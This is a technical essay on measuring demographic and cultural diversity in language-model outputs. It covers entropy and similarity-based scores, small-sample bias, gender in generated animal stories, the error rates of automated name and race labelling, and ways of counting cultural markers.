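All of these scores treat any two groups as equally different. A list of people from Norway, Sweden and Kenya gets the same score as one from Norway, Peru and Kenya. Tom Leinster and Christina Cobbold, writing about ecology in 2012, proposed measures that also take a similarity zᵢⱼ for each pair of groups, from 0 for completely different to 1 for identical, as *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond* (2015) describes. At order 2 the measure is

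D = 1 / Σᵢⱼ pᵢ zᵢⱼ pⱼ,

or one divided by the average similarity of two people drawn at random. With equal shares and a similarity of 0.5 between Norway and Sweden, the first list scores 2.25 instead of 3. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) interprets the result as an effective number of completely dissimilar groups, and *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (2026) applies the measure to places in generated images.

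This rewards breadth but requires someone to supply the similarities. Biologists can use the time since two species diverged, but human groups have no comparable measure. An evaluator who knows little about a region may rate its peoples as nearly identical, so that including several of them adds almost nothing to the score.

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, measure diversity without sorting items into groups. The evaluator makes a table of the similarity between every pair of items in a sample of n, divides each entry by n and computes the table's eigenvalues. These sum to 1, so they can be used in place of group shares. The score is the exponential of the eigenvalues' entropy. According to *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), it runs from 1, when all the items are identical, to n, when they are completely different. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends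 it to the other Hill numbers.

Unlike the Leinster–Cobbold measures, the Vendi score depends on how attributes combine. In the earlier list of films, half star Black men and half star white women. We can give two stars a similarity of 1 if they share both race and gender, 0.5 if they share one and 0 if they share neither. This list then has a Vendi score of 2.0, while a list split evenly among all four combinations of race and gender scores 2.83. The Leinster–Cobbold score is 2 for both lists because their average similarity is the same.

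Researchers often compute similarity from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content. A Vendi score based on embeddings of whole answers measures differences in topic and wording as well as in who appears. To measure representation, researchers have to compute similarity from the attributes of the people in the answers.

An evaluator who scores several attributes may want to combine them into a single score. Google PAIR contrasts the mean distance from the targets with the largest distance. Suppose one answer misses its targets for gender, ethnicity and age by 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, and another misses all three by 0.25. The first answer is better by the mean (0.2 against 0.25), but the second is better by the maximum (0.25 against 0.4). The maximum is safer if neglecting any one attribute would be a serious fault, but publishing the separate scores avoids having to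 choose between them.

### Small samples

An answer that names three people can't cover five groups. Its entropy is at most 1.58 bits, while the maximum for five groups is 2.32. Even if each name is equally likely to come from any of the five groups, the entropy usually falls below 1.58 because two of the three people often come from the same group. The average is 1.20 bits, about half the five-group maximum.

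Entropy from few observations is too low on average because chance makes a small sample look less even than its source. A standard approximation puts the shortfall at

(K − 1) / 2n nats

for K groups and n people. A nat is the unit of entropy with natural logarithms and equals 1.44 bits. For eight regions and 30 names, the shortfall is 7/60, or about 0.12 nats, so eight equally common regions would look like 7.1 effective ones. The approximation is rougher for very short lists. For three names and five groups it gives 0.96 bits, while the true shortfall is 1.12.

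Averaging more answers doesn't remove this bias. A thousand three-name answers from the balanced source would still average 1.20 bits, whereas pooling their 3,000 names would give almost exactly 2.32. Scores calculated within answers therefore favour models that write longer lists. Lahoti and colleagues illustrate their method with a request for inspiring chief executives. The original answer named Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates, and the revised one named ten people, including two women, Mary Barra and Ginni Rometty. The revised list has a gender entropy of 0.72 bits, but pairs of names drawn at random from it average only 0.36 bits. Half the score comes from the length of the list, so comparisons between models should use lists of equal length.

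Measuring the shares of small groups takes many more answers. If 3% of a model's characters are Buddhist, there is a 40% chance that none of 30 characters will be, and a 5% chance that none of 100 will. An evaluator who sees no Buddhists among 30 characters can't conclude that the model never produces them. Small samples also make the shares of large groups uncertain. When the true share of women is one half, the share among 30 characters will usually be between about a third and two-thirds.

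Zheng and colleagues checked whether sampling error could explain their results. They calculated how a model that matched the population exactly would score with the same number of usable characters, and found that its overall divergence would rarely exceed 0.033 by chance. The lowest divergence they observed was more than fifteen times that. This check is worth copying because it helps distinguish a real departure from the target from small-sample noise.

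Giving two sources the same number of attempts isn't always fair either. Shur-Ofry and colleagues compared their models with the first ten people who replied to the nineteenth-century question on X. Those people made 28 suggestions, covering 25 different figures. The entropy of their answers was 4.6 bits, close to the maximum of 4.8 for 28 suggestions, so the sample was too small to show how diverse the human answers were. The models kept repeating four or five names, and more answers would probably have added little, so the real gap was larger than the measured one.

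Wright and colleagues address this problem by estimating coverage, the share of the source's output that belongs to kinds already seen. The estimate depends mainly on how many kinds have appeared exactly once. If 22 of the 25 figures appeared once and three appeared twice, which fits the reported entropy, coverage was about 22%, and about 78% of further suggestions should be new. Three more replies contained nine figures, of whom seven, or 78%, were new. Wright and colleagues then thin out the better-covered samples until all samples have the same coverage. This adjustment matters most for open-ended categories such as names, nationalities or castes. When a category has only two or three common groups, a sample of 30 people usually includes them all.

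### Answers that name nobody

Some answers name no people. If a user asks "Can you name a few CEOs?" and the model replies "Yes", there are no shares to put into the formula. Lahoti and colleagues give such an answer an entropy of 0 and a max-gap of 1, the worst possible scores. They also mark it as unhelpful and report the share of prompts that produced names, which was only 26% for the unmodified model.

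The rule is useful because, if the evaluator dropped these answers, a model that refused 99 requests and answered one with a diverse list would score very well. But the rule doesn't distinguish between naming nobody and naming people who are all alike. It can also penalize the model for a software error, when the name-finding program misses people named in an answer.

Counting answers that name no one as zero can change how two methods compare. Lahoti and colleagues tested one method that gave the model five examples with written-out reasoning, and another that had it criticise and revise its own answer, also after examples. The first had an average ethnic entropy of 0.60 bits and the second 0.38, but the first named people in 86% of its answers and the second in only 56%. Dividing by these shares gives the average among answers with names, which is 0.70 bits for the first method and 0.68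 for the second. Nearly the whole difference therefore came from how often they named anyone. For gender, the first method leads by 0.27 bits to 0.23 when answers without names count as zero, but trails by 0.31 to 0.41 when they are excluded.

Zheng and colleagues report the share of characters with a usable label separately from the mix of groups among those characters. When prompts demanded demographic details, the typical share with a usable label was at least 80% for every model and attribute. The lowest share was 3.3%, or one character in 30, which is far too few to describe a mix. When prompts left the details out, only gender appeared often enough to compare all six models. A drawback of separating the two measures is that models with the same mix get the same divergence even if one rarely mentions the attribute, so readers need both numbers.

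### 23,800 stories about animals

Characters without a gender are a harder case of the same problem, because a person or animal does appear in the text. Finkley and colleagues at the University of Washington gave six models the start of a story in which an animal says, for example, "I must go to the river", and asked for a continuation of up to three sentences. The animal was a bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit, and the destination was a river, farm, kitchen or store. They ran each combination 50 times at each of two or three temperatures per model, producing 23,800 stories.

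Of the animals, 57% were neutral or ungendered, 41% masculine and 2% feminine, judged by their pronouns. Only two stories used "they" for a single animal, so the neutral stories were not a form of non-binary representation. More than half of the feminine characters were cats. Eight of the 3,400 stories about bears had a feminine bear. The software's labels were fairly accurate, but in a check of 200 stories, a fifth of those it labelled feminine were not, so the 2% may be slightly too high.

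The human comparison comes from an earlier survey by The Pudding (2025), a data-journalism outlet. It gave 1,327 people a nearly identical opening with a randomly chosen animal, without telling them that the study was about gender. Of their stories, 46.7% were neutral, 39.8% masculine and 13.4% feminine. Finkley and colleagues conclude that the models were six times less likely than people to write a feminine animal. However, people saw only the river version. In the models' 5,950 river stories, 2.8% of the animals were feminine, so the difference on the same version is a little under five times. The models' river stories also had a smaller share of masculine animals (31.6%) than the human stories, but among animals with a gender, 92% were masculine, compared with 75% in the human stories. The people were readers of one outlet who chose to take part, so they are a useful comparison but not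 a representative sample of the public.

How diverse the models look depends on how the evaluator treats neutral animals. Across all 23,800 stories, counting neutral as a third category gives an entropy of 1.11 bits, or 70% of the maximum, while dropping the neutral animals gives 0.29 bits, or 29% of the maximum. (The rounded shares of 57%, 41% and 2% give 1.10 and 0.27 bits.) The table shows the results of both methods for each model.

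| | Neutral or no pronoun (%) | Masculine (%) | Feminine (%) | Entropy, neutral included (max. 1.58 bits) | Entropy, neutral dropped (max. 1 bit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3 | 11.5 | 3.2 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9 | 27.9 | 0.2 | 0.87 | 0.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0 | 34.3 | 3.8 | 1.14 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o | 57.0 | 40.2 | 2.8 | 1.14 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6 | 62.7 | 1.7 | 1.05 | 0.18 |
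| GPT-5.1 | 33.0 | 65.2 | 1.8 | 1.03 | 0.18 |
| People | 46.7 | 39.8 | 13.4 | 1.43 | 0.81 |

OLMo 3 is the least diverse model when neutral is included as a category, because 85% of its animals are neutral. Dropping neutral makes it the most diverse model, because feminine animals are a fifth of the few that have a gender. People score higher than every model either way.

In UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), Melanie Walsh, the study's senior author, suggests that AI companies use neutrality to avoid gender bias. The researchers could test the models only from outside, so this remains a hypothesis. But the possibility makes it risky to count neutral as an ordinary category, because a model that calls half its animals "he" and half "it" has 1 bit of entropy, the same as one that calls half "he" and half "she".

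Dropping the neutral animals hides the models' most common outcome and can leave very few stories to score. Mistral's 0.2%, for instance, consists of nine feminine cats. Zheng and colleagues' method works better here than either entropy alone. It would show that OLMo 3 gives 15% of its animals a gender and that 78% of those are masculine.

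## Labelling people automatically

All the scores above depend on labels. Most evaluators can't label the people in thousands of answers by hand, so they use software. The software can rely on pronouns and descriptions, infer labels from names, look people up in a database or use another language model. Each method makes its own errors, and some of these affect the scores in the same way as a real change in diversity.

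### Real people and invented characters

A living chemist recommended by a model has a gender and an ethnicity, and is the best authority on both. Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024), in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, argue that nobody can measure the error rate of gender and ethnicity labels without asking the people concerned. An invented chemist has only the gender and ethnicity that the text implies. If the story refers to the chemist as "she", the right label is "woman". If it gives only the name Wei Zhang, neither "man" nor "woman" is false, but the text supports neither, so the character's gender is unmarked.

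Readers still form impressions from names, and an evaluator may want to measure those impressions. They are different from identity, so the results should call them perceived gender or perceived ethnicity. Gautam and colleagues accept research on how people perceive names. They consider it "marginally acceptable" to assign imaginary people to groups by name, but reject any conclusion about real people that rests on names alone. Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023), in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, are less strict and allow estimates for a whole population if researchers have surveyed some of its members to check the errors.

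This disagreement matters less for generated text than for, say, a study of job applicants. Real people whom a model recommends often have public biographies, so an evaluator can look them up instead of guessing from their names. Names are more useful for invented characters, who have no biography.

### Pronouns and explicit descriptions

The most cautious method uses only what the text states. Software finds each person, works out which words refer to that person, and assigns labels such as "woman" for "she" or "Korean" for "a surgeon from Seoul". If it finds no evidence, it leaves the person unlabelled. This works best for the gender of invented characters. With real people, a pronoun shows only how the model described them, which may be wrong.

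The typical error is attaching a word to the wrong person, as in the earlier example of the bear and the farmer. "They" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to several people, one non-binary person, or someone whose gender the writer left open.

Even a low error rate can distort the count of a rare group. In the animal stories, masculine labels outnumber feminine ones by about 18 to 1. If the software mislabelled just 1% of masculine animals as feminine, those mistakes would make up nearly a fifth of all feminine labels, about the error rate the researchers found. Evaluators should therefore check a sample from each label, since a random sample of 200 stories would include only about four with a feminine animal.

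Ethnicity and religion pose a further problem because a text may mention them for only some people. If a story describes one of its ten characters as Korean and doesn't mention the others' ethnicity, 100% of the labelled characters are Korean. The number of unlabelled characters therefore matters here too.

### Name lists and name classifiers

A name list records how often each name belongs to each group in a reference population, such as people born in the United States. Lockhart and colleagues use the example of Leslie. If 77% of the Leslies on the list are women, the software labels every Leslie a woman and gets the other 23% wrong. A name classifier learns from patterns of letters instead, so it can also label names missing from its training data.

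Lockhart and colleagues compared both kinds of software with the self-descriptions of 19,924 people who had written social science articles. The most popular gender tool, genderize.io, was wrong about 4.6% of them, but it made errors 3.5 times as often for women as for men. It got 13% of Chinese men and 43% of Chinese women wrong. It also got every non-binary author wrong, because it has no non-binary label. It was wrong about 57% of transgender authors, and 92% of the transgender authors it got wrong were non-binary.

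For race and ethnicity, the best tool was wrong about 14% of authors overall. It mislabelled fewer than 10% of white, Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese authors, but between 55% and 80% of those who were Black, Filipino, or Middle Eastern and North African. These figures are generous, since the researchers counted a label as correct if it matched any of the groups an author had chosen. (Gautam and colleagues cite this study for overall error rates of up to 86%, but 86% was the accuracy of the best race tool. The worst had an error rate of 53%.)

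Only 14% of the authors Lockhart and colleagues contacted took part, and the overall rates depend on who responded. The researchers expect the rates for particular groups, such as Chinese women, to apply better to other samples.

Unequal error rates can make a gap appear where none exists. Suppose a model names 100 Chinese women and 100 Chinese men. At the error rates above, the software would label 57 of the women and 13 of the men as women, so a balanced list would appear to be 35% female.

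More training data won't fix this, because writing names in the Latin alphabet removes some of the evidence. In Chinese characters, 张伟 is a masculine name and 张薇 a feminine one, but both become "Zhang Wei" in English. Black and white Americans also share many surnames, a legacy of slavery. *Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026) tested race labels on 19,998 North Carolina voters who had stated their own race. A tool that used only surnames labelled 82% of the Black voters as white and 17% correctly. Adding each voter's neighbourhood raised the correct share to 63%, but stories rarely give a character's address. Two tools that used full names labelled 64% and 72% correctly.

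Name tools also fail when the text comes from a different place than the reference population. Andrea is usually a woman's name in the United States and a man's name in Italy, so an American list would mislabel most of the Andreas in a story set in Rome. One classifier trained on American voters correctly labelled 74% of the North Carolina voters, but only 56% of a sample of authors cited in political science journals. That sample deliberately included many hard cases, but weighting it to match all the cited authors raised the figure to only 62%.

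Names are therefore most useful when a story contains no better evidence, the name list fits the story's setting and the groups have distinctive names. Lockhart and colleagues recommend leaving out groups for which accuracy is low, so researchers can't use names to answer some questions. Comparing Black and white American characters is one of the hardest cases.

### Probabilities instead of a best guess

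An evaluator can count each Leslie as 0.77 of a woman and 0.23 of a man, instead of labelling every Leslie a woman. A hundred Leslies then count as 77 women and 23 men, which is correct if the name list fits the population.

Pipal and colleagues tested this on their voters, of whom exactly 25% were Black. The table shows the percentage of Black voters that each of two tools would have reported.

| | Best guess | Probabilities |
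|---|---|---|
| Full-name classifier | 22.2 | 24.7 |
| Surnames only | 5.5 | 15.1 |

Using probabilities improved both tools, but made only the better one usable. The probabilities are no more accurate than the reference population they come from. If a language model gives the name Leslie only to women, the 77% figure is wrong for its stories, and averaging won't correct the error.

Adding up probabilities also makes short lists look too diverse. For example, if a list contains two people named Leslie, their probabilities give shares of 77% and 23%, which have an entropy of 0.78 bits. But the list contains either two people of the same gender, with an entropy of 0, or one of each, with an entropy of 1 bit. The chance of one of each is 2 × 0.77 × 0.23, so the average entropy is 0.35 bits. Adding up probabilities is suitable for estimating shares across many pooled answers, but not for scoring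 the diversity of each short answer separately.

They are also a poor way to compare groups. Among the same voters, 73% of Black people and 20% of white people were registered Democrats, a gap of 53 percentage points. Best guesses understated this gap by 36% to 65%, depending on the tool, and probabilities by 58% to 81%. Probabilities shrink the gap because a voter with a 50% probability of being Black adds half a person to the Black average and most of the other half to the white one, which pulls the two averages together. An evaluator checking whether Black characters are more often the struggling student than the star would have the same problem.

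### Looking people up

When a text names real people, software can look up their gender and ethnicity instead of guessing. Lahoti and colleagues used a program that finds the names in an answer and matches them to entries in a knowledge graph, which records both attributes. This is the best method for lists of well-known people, but it can't label invented characters.

The main weakness of looking people up in a database is that some have no entry. The missing people are unlikely to be a random selection, because databases tend to cover famous people best. Suppose a model names six men and four women, and the database has all the men but only two of the women. The measured share of women is then 25% instead of 40%. A developer who made the model recommend less famous people could find that the score hardly changed, because most of the new names had no entry and were left out. The evaluator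 should publish the share of names that had an entry, and look up a sample of the others by hand.

Entries also go out of date, for example when a singer comes out as non-binary or changes nationality after the last update. Some facts don't fit in one field. Elon Musk, who was on Flan-PaLM's list of chief executives, was born in South Africa and became an American citizen, so his label depends on whether the database records birthplace or citizenship. The software can also match a name to the wrong entry when two people share it.

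The labels may also cover few categories. Lahoti and colleagues' study, for example, uses only "male", "female" and "other". With these categories, an evaluator has to check that "other" contains only recorded genders, because if the software also puts empty fields there, missing data will look like greater diversity.

An AI agent with web search can do some of this work without a fixed database. Dasanaike (2026), in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, used one to check the race labels of 108 local officials in the United States. The agent found a published race for 105 of them, and the labels matched in 103 cases. It also found that the original dataset had labelled four officials wrongly. The agent cites its sources, so a person can check them. However, the test covered only officials, who are easier to find online than most people.

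### Asking a model judge

A model judge reads a name or a passage and chooses one category from a list. It can combine all the clues in a passage, including names, places, customs and pronouns, and it works for countries that have no name lists. The best tests so far gave models only names, sometimes with a location, so they are weak evidence of how well models label whole stories.

Dasanaike compared models with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), the standard American method, which combines names with the racial makeup of an area. The table shows the percentage of voters in each group whom three methods labelled correctly. The sample was 10,000 Florida voters, with equal numbers from each group. Each method had the voter's full name and county.

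| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 88 | 82 | 92 | 73 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 91 | 49 | 91 | 51 |
| BISG with first and middle names | 92 | 67 | 93 | 60 |

Gemini did much better than BISG for Black and Asian voters, while GPT-4.1 mini did much worse. Removing the county lowered both models' overall accuracy by only about one percentage point, which is encouraging for generated text. Removing the first name as well lowered Gemini's accuracy by another 13 points.

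Newer models do not always label people more accurately. In October 2026, Dasanaike reported results for 35 models, tested on 2,000 voters from each of four states. Gemini 3.8 Flash was the most accurate in every state, labelling about 75% to 81% of the voters correctly, but GPT-6 Luna did slightly worse than the much older GPT-4o in all four. More reasoning can also reduce accuracy. GPT-5.4 mini was right 73% of the time with reasoning switched off, but only 33% of the time with reasoning set to high, when it labelled 91% of a balanced sample as white. An evaluator who switched on reasoning halfway through a project could wrongly record a sharp fall in diversity.

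Accuracy also depends on how the instruction is worded. In the first version of *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026), it ranged from 75.7% to 81.3% across six ways of asking about the same Florida voters.

Outside the United States, accuracy depends on how well names distinguish groups. Gemini 3.0 Flash correctly labelled 97% of Armenian Orthodox voters in Lebanon but only 34% of Greek Catholics. It identified the caste category of 75% of people in land records from Bihar, where many surnames indicate caste, and of 58% of village council heads in Rajasthan, where fewer do. Dasanaike also found that when groups share names, models tend to choose the largest group too often, which makes a varied set of characters look more uniform than it is.

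A model may label a person using facts memorized from its training data instead of inferring anything from the name. This doesn't seem to explain the results for voters, because the models also beat BISG in Alabama and South Carolina, which never post their voter files publicly, and stayed accurate on made-up names. Memorized facts do help a model label famous people such as Yao Ming, so an accuracy rate measured on celebrities doesn't apply to invented characters.

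A model that labels invented characters stands in for readers, and its judgements may be closer to some readers' than to others'. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) found that models' judgements on other subjective tasks, such as rating politeness, came closest to those of white, college-educated people.

### Allowing "unknown"

Some names carry too little information for any label. Gautam and colleagues describe two common ways to handle them. Giving such names the most likely label produces systematic errors, and leaving them out changes the mix of people in the data. Lockhart and colleagues suggest separating names for which there is little data from names that are common but mixed, such as Leslie. More data could help with the first group, but only further evidence from the text can help with the second.

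Pipal and colleagues asked three models for the gender of 10,000 Chinese names in Latin letters and allowed them to answer "Unknown". Claude Haiku 4.5 gave that answer for 92% of the names and Gemini 2.5 Flash for 72%. On the names they did label, they chose the more common gender for the name 85% and 88% of the time, respectively, compared with 70% for genderize.io. But genderize.io labelled 79% of the names, including many hard ones. On the 735 names that both Haiku and genderize.io labelled, the two were equally accurate.

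That caution suits ambiguous names, and a character called Wei Zhang should probably stay unlabelled. But it can also leave some groups labelled "Unknown" more often than others. Among the North Carolina voters, Haiku gave no usable label to 75% of Black people and 68% of white people, compared with 29% of Asian people and 18% of Hispanic people. In some of these cases, Haiku refused to classify anyone's race.

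When Haiku gave a label, it was right 89% of the time, the highest rate of any tool. Yet its estimate of the sample's makeup was one of the worst. Its labels put the Black share of the sample at 9.7%, when the true share was 25%. Most of this gap arose because Haiku left Black people unlabelled more often than others. Of the people it labelled in the four main groups, only about 14% were Black, and it labelled a third of those as something else.

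Rewording the request changed how many labels were missing. In a test on 200 voters, telling Haiku that the labels were for academic research raised the share of voters with a label from 50% to 82%, but accuracy among labelled voters fell from 80% to 61%. Asking for "ethnic or cultural background" instead of race reduced the share with a label to 1%. In another check, repeated runs with the same wording gave identical labels for all 200 names, so an evaluator who only repeats the same request might not notice that the labels depend on its wording.

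An evaluator should allow "unknown" as a label, keep the wording fixed, and use people of known identity to check whether some groups go unlabelled more often than others. When comparing two labelling tools, the evaluator should use only the names that both labelled.

### Thirty names per question

Wang, Pan and colleagues (2025) used a model judge throughout *Multilingual Prompting for Improving LLM Generation Diversity*. (This is a different team from the one behind the fairness benchmarks described earlier.) They tested whether asking a question in several languages produces more varied answers. They took 105 questions about people in different professions from Lahoti and colleagues' dataset. For each prompting strategy, they asked every question three times and requested exactly ten names each time, for a total of 30 names per question.

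The baseline strategy used three paraphrased prompts in English. A "multicultural" strategy kept the prompts in English but told the model it was an English-, Chinese- or Japanese-speaking assistant. A "multilingual" strategy gave the same cues and translated the prompts into those languages. Enhanced versions of both added a persona, such as a man born in Beijing whose favourite food is Peking duck. For comparison, the researchers tried other methods, including "step-by-step recall", in which the model receives its earlier names and adds ten more.

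GPT-4o-mini then labelled each person's likely nationality, ethnicity and region. It was given only the name, not the profession, and the instruction did not include "unknown" as an option. It had to choose from eight options for region but could write anything for nationality and ethnicity. The table shows the entropy of GPT-4o's answers as a share of the maximum possible with 30 names.

| | Nationality | Ethnicity | Region |
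|---|---|---|---|
| English paraphrases | 0.335 | 0.421 | 0.190 |
| Step-by-step recall | 0.408 | 0.519 | 0.208 |
| English with cultural cues | 0.386 | 0.456 | 0.240 |
| Translated, with cultural cues | 0.465 | 0.500 | 0.281 |

Translated prompts had the highest average of the three scores, and multilingual prompting also scored highest for the study's three other models.

The researchers judged whether the labels were reasonable for 20 names per strategy and put the accuracy at about 90%. Eighteen correct out of 20 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 70% to 97%, so this check could miss a large difference in accuracy between strategies. Pooling the nine strategies would give 180 checks and an interval of about 85% to 94%, but it would hide those differences.

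An error rate of 10% can change the score substantially. Suppose all 30 people are American, and the judge mislabels three of them, each with a different foreign nationality. The true entropy is zero, but the measured score is 0.13, more than a third of the baseline's score for nationality. Errors would lower the score instead if the judge tended to mistake foreigners for Americans. Twenty checks are too few to tell which kind of error is more common.

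Free-text labels can raise measured diversity even when every label is right. In an example from the paper, GPT-4o-mini gave Yao Ming's nationality as "Chinese" and his ethnicity as "Han Chinese". If it wrote "Chinese" as the ethnicity of the next person from the same group, the formula would count two ethnicities. A list of ten white Americans, ten Han Chinese people and ten Japanese people has an entropy of 1.58 bits. If the model labels five of the Han Chinese people "Chinese" instead, the entropy rises to 1.92 bits. On the study's scale, that is an increase from 0.32 to 0.39, almost as large as the gain in ethnic diversity from translated prompts in the table.

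Inconsistent labels make the ethnicity scores hard to trust, but they can't explain the whole result, because the score for region also rose and the judge had to pick regions from a fixed list. Step-by-step recall scored highest for ethnicity but barely beat the baseline for region. It may have found more ethnic groups within the same regions, or the judge may have used more names for the same groups. Using a fixed list of ethnicities, or merging equivalent labels before scoring, would have settled the question.

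### People who do not exist

A model judge will assign a nationality to any name, even one that the language model made up. Wang and colleagues checked for invented names among those the judge had labelled Chinese, sampling 105 pairs of a name and a profession from each of four strategies. Three crowdworkers searched for each name on Google and Wikipedia and reported whether it belonged to someone in that profession. The researchers reviewed the cases where the crowdworkers disagreed.

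| | Prompts in English | Prompts in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Basic cultural cues | 77 of 105 (73.3%) | 92 of 105 (87.6%) |
| Added persona | 85 of 105 (81.0%) | 97 of 105 (92.4%) |

With basic cues in English, more than a quarter of the names failed the check. Chinese prompts did better than English ones by more than chance would easily explain, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 percentage points for the basic cues. The exact rates are less certain, because the crowdworkers lived in the United States and only had to be fluent in English, so they may have missed real people who are famous mainly in China. They may also have accepted some invented names, since a common Chinese name probably belongs to somebody in almost any profession.

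An invented singer counts as much as a real one in the entropy score. Suppose a list has 20 Americans and ten Chinese people, three of whom don't exist. Its nationality entropy is 0.92 bits, or 0.83 without those three. The difference is modest, but a user who searches for the three singers will find nothing, and no Chinese singer gains an audience from their inclusion. Wang and colleagues checked only Chinese names, so we don't know how much each strategy's overall score would fall without invented people.

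When the prompt asks for real people, evaluators should confirm that each person exists and works in the stated profession before assigning any label. This check doesn't apply to stories, where the task is to invent people. Looking up names in a knowledge graph can automate part of the check, because invented people have no entry, but it also excludes real people who are too obscure to have one. Evaluators can search for the missing names to separate the two groups, then score the real people and report the invented ones as errors.

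## Measuring cultural diversity and variety within a group

Cultures are even harder to list than genders or religions, and not even a rough list of the world's cultures exists. *Extrinsic Evaluation of Cultural Competence in Large Language Models* (Bhatt and Diaz, 2024) used 193 nationalities, and *CULTURE-GEN* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) used 110 countries and regions. Shur-Ofry and colleagues noted that cultural diversity has no single accepted metric, and sorted their nineteenth-century figures into Western and non-Western.

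Cultures also overlap. Li and colleagues' list of regions puts Finland in both Western Europe and the Nordic countries, and Nigeria in an "African-Islamic" region, although roughly half of Nigerians are Christians. One dish can belong to several countries. The shares of cultures can then add up to more than 100%, so an evaluator can't put them directly into the entropy formula.

Researchers often use nationality as a proxy for culture because surveys and databases record it. Bhatt and Diaz chose it for that reason, but warn that every country contains many communities. In the stories about Indian births, weddings and deaths, for example, counting nationalities would not have shown that dominant castes were overrepresented.

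### A story about dinner

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MAKIEval*, asked models for about fifty words on a person having dinner. Suppose a model replied with this invented story:

> Kemi got home to Lagos after dark. Her mother had made jollof rice, and her brother had ordered a pizza. Grandmother said grace, then asked why nobody had waited for Uncle Tunde. Kemi put the best piece of meat on his plate and covered it. "He'll say he isn't hungry," she said.

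Ways to measure the culture in a generated text include counting its cultural markers, linking those markers to countries, classifying the outlook the text expresses, and rating how well its details fit a culture.

### Counting cultural markers

A cultural marker is a word or detail that points to a culture. Kemi, Lagos and jollof rice are clear cases here, and the grace before dinner is a less certain one. To avoid choosing markers by hand, Bhatt and Diaz ranked words with a standard formula called TF-IDF. They pooled all of a model's texts for each nationality and looked for words that were common in one pool and rare in the others. In its simplest form, the score of a word w for a nationality c is

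f(w, c) × log(N / n(w)),

where f is the number of times the word appears in that nationality's texts, N is the number of nationalities and n is the number whose texts contain the word. If "Lagos" appears only in the Nigerian texts, each use counts for log 193, or about 5.3. If "rice" appears in the texts of all 193 nationalities, it counts for nothing.

Bhatt and Diaz asked six models to write children's stories on 35 topics and to explain 345 others, naming a nationality in each prompt. The texts differed more between nationalities than between repeated answers for the same nationality, so the models were adapting to the prompt. In GPT-3.5's stories for Nigerian children, the fifteen highest-scoring words included "Kemi", "Tunde" and "Lagos", but also "heron" and "Simba". *Simba* is the Swahili word for lion, and Swahili is an East African language, while Nigeria is in West Africa. The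 scores therefore reflect what is distinctive about the model's portrayal of Nigeria, including its mistakes. Bhatt and Diaz also note that the names in these lists are typical of each country's ethnic majority.

They then tested whether countries with similar values, according to two international surveys, received similar texts. The rank correlations were weak, mostly slightly positive with one survey and slightly negative with the other. This is good evidence that a model's vocabulary can't be used to measure a country's values. It is weaker evidence about whether the stories express those values, because the texts were compared by their shared words and phrases, and two stories with the same moral can use different words.

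Li and colleagues counted distinct cultural items instead of ranking words. They gave three models sentences to complete, such as "My neighbor is Nigerian. For dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat", and collected 100 completions for each of 110 cultures and eight topics. They used GPT-4 to extract specific items, which they call culture symbols, and discarded vague phrases such as "traditional Albanian music". For the two open models, Llama 2 and Mistral, they then calculated how strongly the model associated each item with each of the 110 cultures, as shares that sum to one. An item counted for a culture if that culture's share was above the average of 1/110 and the model had used the item when writing about that culture. A culture's diversity score is the number of different items that counted for it.

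The assignments show which nationalities the models associate with each activity, and these associations may be wrong. Mistral linked qi gong, a Chinese exercise practice, to six nationalities, including Austrian. It linked swimming to 46. Giving each of the 46 full credit for swimming makes them all look slightly richer culturally without distinguishing any of them. An evaluator could instead split the credit, giving each nationality 1/46.

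Li and colleagues treat the number of symbols as a measure of a model's cultural knowledge, and report that it correlates with how often a culture appears in training data. Their own results make this doubtful. They counted mentions in RedPajama, an open re-creation of the data behind Llama models. Even so, the correlation for Llama 2 was negative on all eight topics, from −0.09 to −0.30, meaning that cultures mentioned more often tended to have fewer symbols. For Mistral, it was as high as 0.35. Li and colleagues suggest that a calibration step they applied only to Mistral may explain the difference.

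Their more convincing finding concerns how the models present a culture. Nearly all of GPT-4's answers about clothing in African-Islamic, Central Asian and South Asian countries contained the word "traditional" or the culture's name. Models also explained some items in brackets, as in "harira (a rich lentil soup)" for an Algerian neighbour's dinner. Algerians don't need that explanation, so the model is writing about them for outsiders. Counting cultural symbols misses this difference, because harira counts as one symbol whether or not the model explains it.

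### Linking markers to countries

Zhao and colleagues used a database instead of a model's associations to decide where each marker comes from. The database, Wikidata, is a public knowledge base that anyone can edit, and each entry lists the names of one thing in many languages. GPT-4o-mini first extracts the foods, books or other relevant items from a text. Software then searches Wikidata for each name, in the language of the prompt and then in English. A name can match several entries ("lemon" could be a fruit or a film), so the software follows the links from each entry to broader categories and keeps the entry only if the links lead to a relevant category, such as food. Finally, it retrieves the item's country of origin.

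The food items in the dinner story are jollof rice, pizza and meat. The table shows the four scores that Zhao and colleagues calculate.

| Score | Calculation | Dinner story |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Specific items (a dish, an ingredient) ÷ all items | 2/3, because "meat" is general |
| Diversity | Number of different items | 3 |
| Specificity | Items linked to the country in question ÷ all items | 1/3, if jollof rice counts as Nigerian |
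| Consensus | Items shared by texts in two languages ÷ items in either | 2/4, if a Spanish version has jollof rice, pizza and fish |

The specificity score depends heavily on one database field, the dish's origin. If the entry for jollof rice lists only Senegal, where historians usually say the dish began, the score for Nigeria falls to zero. Origin is also a poor guide to what people eat now, since pizza counts as Italian even when a family in Lagos orders it.

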